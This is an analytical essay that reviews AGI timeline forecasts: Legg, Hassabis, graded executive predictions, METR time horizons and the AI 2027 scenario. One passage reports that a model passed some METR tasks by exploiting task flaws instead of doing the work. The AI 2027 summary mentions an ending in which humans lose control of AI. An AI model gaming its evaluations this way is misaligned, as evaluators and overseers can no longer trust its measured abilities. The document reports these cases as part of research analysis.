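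A familiar joke is that AGI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster put the chance at 50% if one was given, and the median expert's date if the prediction came from a group.

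Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Those made decades apart cannot all be right, because "twenty years" meant 1980 to someone predicting in 1960 and 2020 to someone predicting in 2000. Armstrong and Sotala mention the common explanation that a date about twenty years off is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the forecaster's career.

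They also tested and rejected the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Among 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result is that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of the others falling in the 16-to-25-year range. AI Impacts later found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their study therefore can't show whether experts predict better than non-experts. The cluster in the 16-to-25-year range doesn't depend on that column, because it appears in all 95 predictions taken together.

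The cluster is still weaker evidence than the joke suggests, because nearly two-thirds of the predictions lie outside it and the forecasters were not independent of one another. In one such collection, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. He adds that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

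Armstrong and Sotala also explain why nobody should expect much skill at forecasting AGI. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get none. People are also much better at predicting how long hard work will take than when a new idea will arrive. As an example, Armstrong and Sotala note that mathematicians seldom try to guess when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

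### Shane Legg and 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. That December he calculated a probability distribution with a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He was therefore predicting a wait of about 19 years, which falls within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster. Unlike Good, he did not change the date as it approached.

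He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had formed this view around 2001, after a book by Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that improve with more computing power or data steadily more valuable, so people would look hard for them and probably find them. He thought that during the 2020s people should be able to train these algorithms on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead to AGI.

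Several steps in that argument came true. Researchers found algorithms that scale, and language models have trained on far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* Legg also predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, which happened in 2022. He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack", and guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years. Large language models arrived at about that time and arguably fill part of that role.

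Legg's success with the early steps is better evidence that he understood what was driving progress than a correct final date alone would be. The predictions collected by Armstrong and Sotala are so spread out that one of them was bound to look good whatever happened. His early success is weaker evidence about the last step, from training on huge amounts of data to AGI.

Carl Shulman, commenting under the 2009 post, objected that the range was too narrow and that, to be 90% confident of an 18-year period, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that most of those he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that his sample was probably biased.

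His forecast has also changed more than its wording suggests. In 2011 he gave the same mode and mean and described the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its median is around 2027, and it implies roughly a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. That chance should fall with every year that passes without AGI.

| Date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028, from the 2011 curve | What Legg said |
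|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | about 50% | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | about 30% | 50% by 2028 |
| November 2026 | under 30% | 65% |

In 2023 Legg's forecast almost exactly matched his old curve. By September 2026 his unchanged 50% was well above the curve, so he had become more optimistic. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still "comfortable" with the forecast that month and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came.

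The 65% comes from Inc. Russia, a business magazine. Its Russian phrase most naturally means "before 2028", which would leave 13 months. But the magazine may have translated loosely. In 2023 Legg joked that people would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, so he was then thinking of the end of 2028, which would leave 25 months.

Inc. Russia reported the increase alongside a run of scientific results in late November. One was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished a series of independent technical checks on 27 November, and the main ones succeeded, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted the problem as solved. If the proof is correct, AI has helped produce a breakthrough that Armstrong and Sotala chose as an example of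 something nobody could date. It is unclear whether the proof changed Legg's mind, because the magazine shows only that the events happened close together.

### What Legg means by minimal AGI

Legg's date is for minimal AGI, which requires only the mental abilities that people typically have. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he said it might be one year away or five, and was "probably" about two. He named several remaining gaps, including continual learning and reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away.

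Legg proposed a test in two stages. First, the system attempts thousands of tasks for which researchers know how well people typically do, and a single failure rules it out. A team then spends a month or two looking for any ordinary mental task that the system can't do, and may examine its inner workings. If they find no such task, he would call it AGI for practical purposes.

The test is much harder than the word "minimal" suggests. Most people would fail it, because hardly anyone performs at a typical level in every one of thousands of tasks. A system could be extremely useful and far better than people at most office work, yet still fail if a patient team found something it did badly. Legg's predicted date could therefore pass without any system meeting his test, even if many other people already agreed that AGI existed.

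Legg places "full AGI" above minimal AGI and defines it as covering everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), he stood by even odds of AGI by 2028 but put practical deployment "decades away", because costs must fall and robotics must mature. His views could therefore be compatible with those of surveyed researchers who expect machines to take over every occupation only late in the century.

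### How far Demis Hassabis has moved

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, has quickly shortened his forecast. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Free Press Journal (2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal*'s profile gave his earlier forecast as three to five years. Other outlets cite longer earlier forecasts.

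Most of the disagreement disappears when the statements are put in chronological order. The December, May and October figures below come from Tom's Guide. The April figure comes from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, known in English as The Paper. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) quotes the other two from recordings.

| When | What Hassabis said | Years implied |
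|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026, at Davos | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, or sooner | About 2030 |
| Around June 2026, at Stanford | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The middle of his range moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029, if an outlet compares it with his December forecast, but the change is little more than a year if the outlet uses his Stanford forecast instead.

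Hassabis may also have changed his definition of AGI. At Davos he required it to show all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and then added physical skill like that of athletes. He said current systems were "nowhere near" this. Marcus agreed with the Davos definition and expects no AGI this decade. In October Hassabis again described AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, but the published accounts don't mention athletes. Leaving out physical skill would make his predicted date earlier even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

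To test for the creative part, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This standard is clear and very high, since Einstein was the only physicist of his time to meet it.

Hassabis's AGI is therefore close to Legg's full AGI. Legg's figures from December 2025 put full AGI in the early 2030s, which matched Hassabis's range at the time. By October, Hassabis expected full AGI at about the date when Legg expected only minimal AGI. Their forecasts for full AGI then differed by several years, although some headlines give "2028" for both men.

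Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with AI agents, although he still counts continual learning among the unsolved problems. 澎湃新闻 also cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, which reported more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. That result is weak evidence about AGI, since Hassabis himself gave protein folding at Davos as an example of an achievement that falls short of it.

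### Predictions that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, including one each by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most, so four out of five is not a fair failure rate for the people who made them. Its verdicts also depend on how it turns each remark into a test.

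| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | First part arguable, second part missed |
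| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for code in general, disputed for Anthropic |

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists and predicted that software would become better than them. AI Forecast Ledger judged his forecast by employment and found that the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But software could have surpassed radiologists without anyone losing a job. The forecast was still wrong, because no system could do a radiologist's whole job in 2021.

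Musk's prediction of a system smarter than any human is the most clearly wrong, because in early 2026 the best models still did much worse than ordinary adults on picture puzzles for children.

Altman's prediction is harder to judge because he wrote only that AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did start handing whole tasks to agents in 2025, which could count as joining the workforce. A material change in what companies produce is more doubtful, because AI of every kind assisted only about 5.7% of work at the end of that year, and agents can account for only part of that.

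Whether Amodei's prediction was right depends on whose code is counted. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't limit this to his own company. AI wrote well below 90% of all code produced in September 2025, so he was wrong on the plain meaning of his words.

In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. That is hard to reconcile with *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, eight months after the deadline. Merged code is what engineers have accepted into the company's products and tools. The two statements could both be true if Amodei was also counting throwaway scripts and experiments, which AI writes in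 large amounts.

Even the less favourable figure is a large rise from the low single digits, where Claude's share had been before February 2025. Someone who had ignored Amodei and expected little change at Anthropic would have been much less accurate than he was. Todd likewise found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

Amodei's larger forecast is still unresolved. According to Free Press Journal, in January 2025 he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028.

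All four wrong forecasts in the table were too early, whereas the LEAP panel's clearest errors were expecting AI to reach certain test scores later than it did. The errors differ because Hinton, Altman and Amodei were forecasting what AI would do in workplaces, and its role there changed more slowly than its test scores.

### Whether company heads gain from early dates

Naming an early date helps people who run AI companies raise money and recruit staff, and it makes their products seem important. Hassabis himself objected at Davos to turning AGI into "a marketing term". Tom's Guide reports that he also admitted meaning some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That motive is unrelated to sales, but it may also lead a forecaster to choose the early end of his range.

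The commercial incentive to predict early AGI explains less than it seems to. Legg settled on his date about nine years before he helped to found DeepMind, so he can't have chosen it to promote the company. As in his case, people who already expect AGI soon are probably more likely to start AI companies. This makes company heads an unrepresentative group, like the company researchers in surveys, but it doesn't mean that any of them are insincere. Commercial interests also don't always favour early dates. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, gains if investors doubt that language models will lead to AGI.

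Hassabis's changes to his forecast are also hard to attribute to money. His financial interests were much the same in January as in May, when he moved his date earlier. In August he handed leadership of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*), although many accounts of the October interview still called him its chief. He then gave his earliest date yet. He is not a disinterested observer, however, because he still runs Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May.

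Company heads see models months before anyone else does, as their defenders point out, but this makes them more reliable about current progress than about the future. When METR's study of Anthropic supported the company's account of its own speed, thezvi reasonably asked in *Quickly, There's No Time* why readers had needed METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal pace. Forecasts are harder to trust. Amodei knew Anthropic's models as well as anyone could when he made his prediction about code, yet the date he gave was too early, even though it was only six months away. Access to an unreleased model helps even less with a forecast for 2029, because the company will have replaced that model several times by then.

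Another reply is that in 2026 several of these people asked for slower progress, which doesn't fit well with promoting a product. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models, but not to pause. Altman agreed, and CNA reports that Legg thought the proposal "worth considering". A cynic can answer that an industry-wide slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead, and that calling a product dangerous advertises its power. Even so, slower releases would cost these companies revenue while they are spending enormous sums on chips.

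The calls for a slowdown are therefore fairly good evidence that the company heads believe their early dates, but much weaker evidence that the dates are right. Simon and Minsky had no AI companies to promote and also believed their predictions, which turned out to be wrong.

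## AI 2027 and forecasts from the length of tasks AI can do

Company heads rarely show how they reached their dates. Some forecasters instead extrapolate the growth of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can do, until it reaches work that takes a person months or years. *AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to use this method, and its authors have changed their dates several times as new measurements came in.

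### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current test set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a result that a program can score. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

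An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. One way to write the curve is

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, which is an even chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4.

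Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. The first is six times the second, so *b* is about 0.77. On that curve, the model has a 93% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 25% chance of completing a 20-hour one.

A horizon of 4.9 hours refers to how long the tasks take humans, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. One of the method's main designers, writing for METR (2026), says a common misreading is that the model can work alone for that long. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

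METR's task lengths are based on professionals who had never seen the projects before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

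### How fast the horizon has grown

METR estimates that the 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5 that August. The latest models have even longer horizons.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
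| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 5 to 61 hours, so the doubling may be partly due to which long tasks METR happened to include.

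The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The horizon would grow 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest.

The estimated doubling time for task length also depends on which tasks are tested. When METR enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The new test set lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

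Horizons have plainly grown faster since 2024, about when developers began training models to reason. If that training gave a single large boost, growth could slow towards one doubling every seven months. If AI research has seen a lasting rise in productivity, a doubling time of four months or less is the better guide. METR compared several curves using models released up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that there are too few measurements to tell the possible curves apart, and curves that fit the past equally well give very different dates.

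### Why the measure has reached its ceiling

METR's test set has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a reason to doubt some of these estimates. METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

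A test measures a model well only if the model fails a fair number of the tasks. The best models now complete most of METR's longest ones, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results. METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how unreliable these measurements can be. The model sometimes passed a task by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if this cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. As of early October, it had not added a model to its main list since Mythos in May.

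The curve-fitting method also affects the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fitting mistake whose correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours in the original test set, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

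Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The choice of sample affects the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem for forecasts, because AI may be improving more slowly at realistic ones.

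The 80% horizon is further from the limit of what METR can measure, since METR has more tasks around three hours long than around 16. It is therefore the better starting point for an extrapolation, although *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that estimates of it still depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

### From three hours to a working year

The extrapolation takes one line:

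wait = doubling time × log2(horizon needed ÷ horizon today)

Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours when METR published its result in May 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 645 times as long, so reaching it would take 9.3 doublings. These would take 37 months at four months each, ending in mid-2029, or 65 months at seven months each, ending in late 2031. These estimates apply doubling times measured for the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which is reasonable because METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

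| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.7 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2029 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

The forecast dates are less sensitive to errors in today's horizon than to the choice of doubling time. If Mythos's true horizon were half as long as estimated, every date would move later by one doubling time. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four moves the forecast date for a one-year horizon later by more than two years.

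Doublings may also speed up. Suppose that each one takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the wait for a one-year horizon falls from 37 months to 25, which brings the date forward to June 2028. If the first takes seven months, the date moves from October 2031 to around the start of 2030.

People who expect such a speed-up argue that a two-year project takes nearly the same skills as a one-year project, whereas going from one minute to two may require new ones. They add that a system as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. This is a good reason to think the curve must bend upwards before AGI, but it doesn't show when the bend starts or how sharp it is.

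None of the dates in the table is for AGI. A model with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks could do very long, well-specified programming tasks but might still be poor at managing people or learning on the job. Forecasters therefore use the horizon to estimate when a narrower event will happen, and then estimate how much longer AGI would take.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety and founded the AI Futures Project. In 2021 he had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the near future. Much of it proved accurate enough that, according to Astral Codex Ten, a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history. He wrote its successor, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped edit it.

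The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Its systems take over much of the company's coding in early 2026. China responds by bringing its AI companies together. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, at a pace its staff can hardly follow. In one ending, competition with China leads people to lose control of AI, and in the other they slow down in time.

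By the time AI 2027 was published, its authors' median forecasts were later than the timeline in its story. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that AI would do well on tests of research skill some time before it could do the job.

The group had built a computer model to forecast the arrival of the "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best programmers at an AI company. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons. Another extended the trend in scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the abilities that RE-Bench leaves out. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland put his own median at 2030, because the model might be flawed or incomplete, and his median for AGI a year later.

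Allowing for unknown problems mostly adds probability to late dates, so Lifland's median moved later while 2027 stayed among his likeliest single years.

### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most thorough criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), two months after the scenario. It examined each of the assumptions in the model's code, which was only about 300 lines long. It mainly criticized the time-horizon curve, in which each doubling could take less time than the last.

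On such a curve, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only 40 months, however many there are. A model with a horizon of three seconds would reach a horizon of one working year in 36 months, compared with 25 months for a model that starts at 3.1 hours. With steady four-month doublings, the lower starting point would delay that by almost four years. A forecast built on this curve gives an early date almost regardless of how capable today's AI is, so the evidence for the curve has to be strong.

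Other readers had the same suspicion. *The practical value of flawed models* had already tried out the group's code with the chance of accelerating growth set to about zero. titotal also objected that the model left out important variables and that a graph the group had circulated did not match its own calculations.

The group conceded that the graph was not close to a typical run of the model, and it dropped one of its arguments for accelerating growth, which relied on AI companies having better models internally than the ones they sell. It also accepted that its RE-Bench forecast conflicted with its time-horizon forecast, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. Lifland, who had checked the critique for errors before publication, had already released a revised model on 8 June 2025. titotal thought that the revision answered some of the objections but that most still stood.

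Above all, titotal wanted people to stop basing life decisions on weak models. In August 2026, Lifland thought his own, more cautious median of 2030 for the superhuman coder had been closer to the truth than the December 2028 date his model had produced.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The group's forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. Lifland made his later in July because he had corrected the model and because a METR trial had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. In December the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

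The table gives the two men's medians. AGI here means the group's top-expert milestone, TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | | | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | | | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
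| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | | |

The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's new test set and its results for the latest models both suggested faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. By the formula above, that change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

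Steady doubling, however, cannot produce his April median of mid-2028. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of a working year. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in September 2029, more than a year after his median. Most of that difference presumably comes from his expectation that each doubling will take less time than the last, the assumption that titotal criticized.

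By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers at AI companies.

The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

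The present uplift is the weakest of the three numbers. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4 in an April survey, but people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029. That range is still narrower than the one in the time-horizon table, which supports the group's preference for the new method.

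A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect from a company with an Automated Coder. When Kokotajlo used his own estimates, he was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because he chose all the inputs and already had a date in mind. The group says in a footnote that its existing views may have influenced its choices, though its members tried not to look at the results first.

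The three forecasters still disagreed widely about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Brendan Halstead gave it the same chance by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Their dates for a 10% chance all fell in the first half of 2027.

The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies holding it back. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group had previously been unclear about this, and its members had made different assumptions. Part of the change in the forecasts between January and August could therefore come from clarifying this assumption.

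### Where "AGI in 2034" came from

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrongly reported in October that he had moved it from 2027 to 2034 that January. The same article also gives 2034 as his date for superintelligence, with automated coding in the early 2030s.

The date was probably not Kokotajlo's forecast even for superintelligence. When the AI Futures Model website launched, it showed results based on Lifland's estimates by default, and these gave later dates than Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project complained in January that several newspapers had presented those results as Kokotajlo's view, and it changed the default. The October article seems to have made the same mistake nine months later, after the group had twice moved its dates earlier.

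### How closely events have followed the scenario

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, grades each of the scenario's numerical predictions by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace of real events at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
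| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |

The authors get 65% by averaging over categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

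Coding uplift received one of the lowest grades, 17%. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a member of the group attributed the grade mostly to a change in the starting estimate. The group had decided that AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than it had thought when it wrote the story. The scenario's starting estimate was therefore too high, but that isn't evidence that uplift has grown slowly since.

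AI 2027 places automated coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and allowing for this moved automated coding to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030.

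In August they raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures used. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group also counted some clear misses. In the story, China merges its AI companies and makes AI computing an overriding priority by mid-2026, but neither had happened. A survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had not moved either.

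Grading a forecast by its pace works less well when the forecast curve steepens over time. In February, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a typical path from the group's original model, and at 0.66 times the speed shown in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. But the typical path gets much steeper in 2026 and reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. To get there from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. At four months per doubling, it would take until February 2028. METR's present tasks are too short to measure a 120-hour horizon reliably.

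## Forecasts from AI speeding up AI research

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows automated coding within a year because AI systems take over the research that improves them. Forecasters could only guess how strong this effect was in real companies until November 2026, when METR published an estimate from inside Anthropic. Within days, several forecasters moved their forecasts to 2027.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

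Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn leads to better AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress into months.

But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose AI does all the research at a company, so that doubling its ability doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long later doublings take if each needs 1.5, 2 or 3 times as much research as the one before.

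| Doubling | 1.5 times as much research | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 7 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 12 months | 41 months |
| Fifth | 4 months | 12 months | 61 months |
| All five | 3 years | 5 years | 13 years |

When each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, the second one takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. The series couldn't actually be endless, because the company would run into some other limit, but ability could rise enormously first. Forecasters call such a rise a software-only singularity if it happens without more computing power. When each doubling needs three times as much research, progress slows. AI's help is still valuable, since the third doubling would take nine years without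 it.

Nobody knows the real figure. The example also exaggerates the feedback today, because people still direct the research and do part of it themselves.

Research gets faster when AI goes from contributing almost nothing to contributing a lot, no matter how quickly later improvements become harder to find, so forecasters can't tell from an early speed-up which case applies.

### Why doubling staff productivity does not double progress

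Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If staff get through twice as much work with the same number of chips, their experiments have to queue. Economists often model this kind of dependence with a formula such as

research output = √(staff productivity × compute)

Doubling productivity alone then multiplies research output by √2, or 1.41. Faster research also speeds up only the algorithmic part of progress, which accounts for about 44% of the growth in effective compute. If that part grows 1.41 times as fast and the rest grows as before, overall progress becomes 0.56 + 0.44 × 1.41, or 1.18, times as fast.

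| Staff productivity | Research output | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

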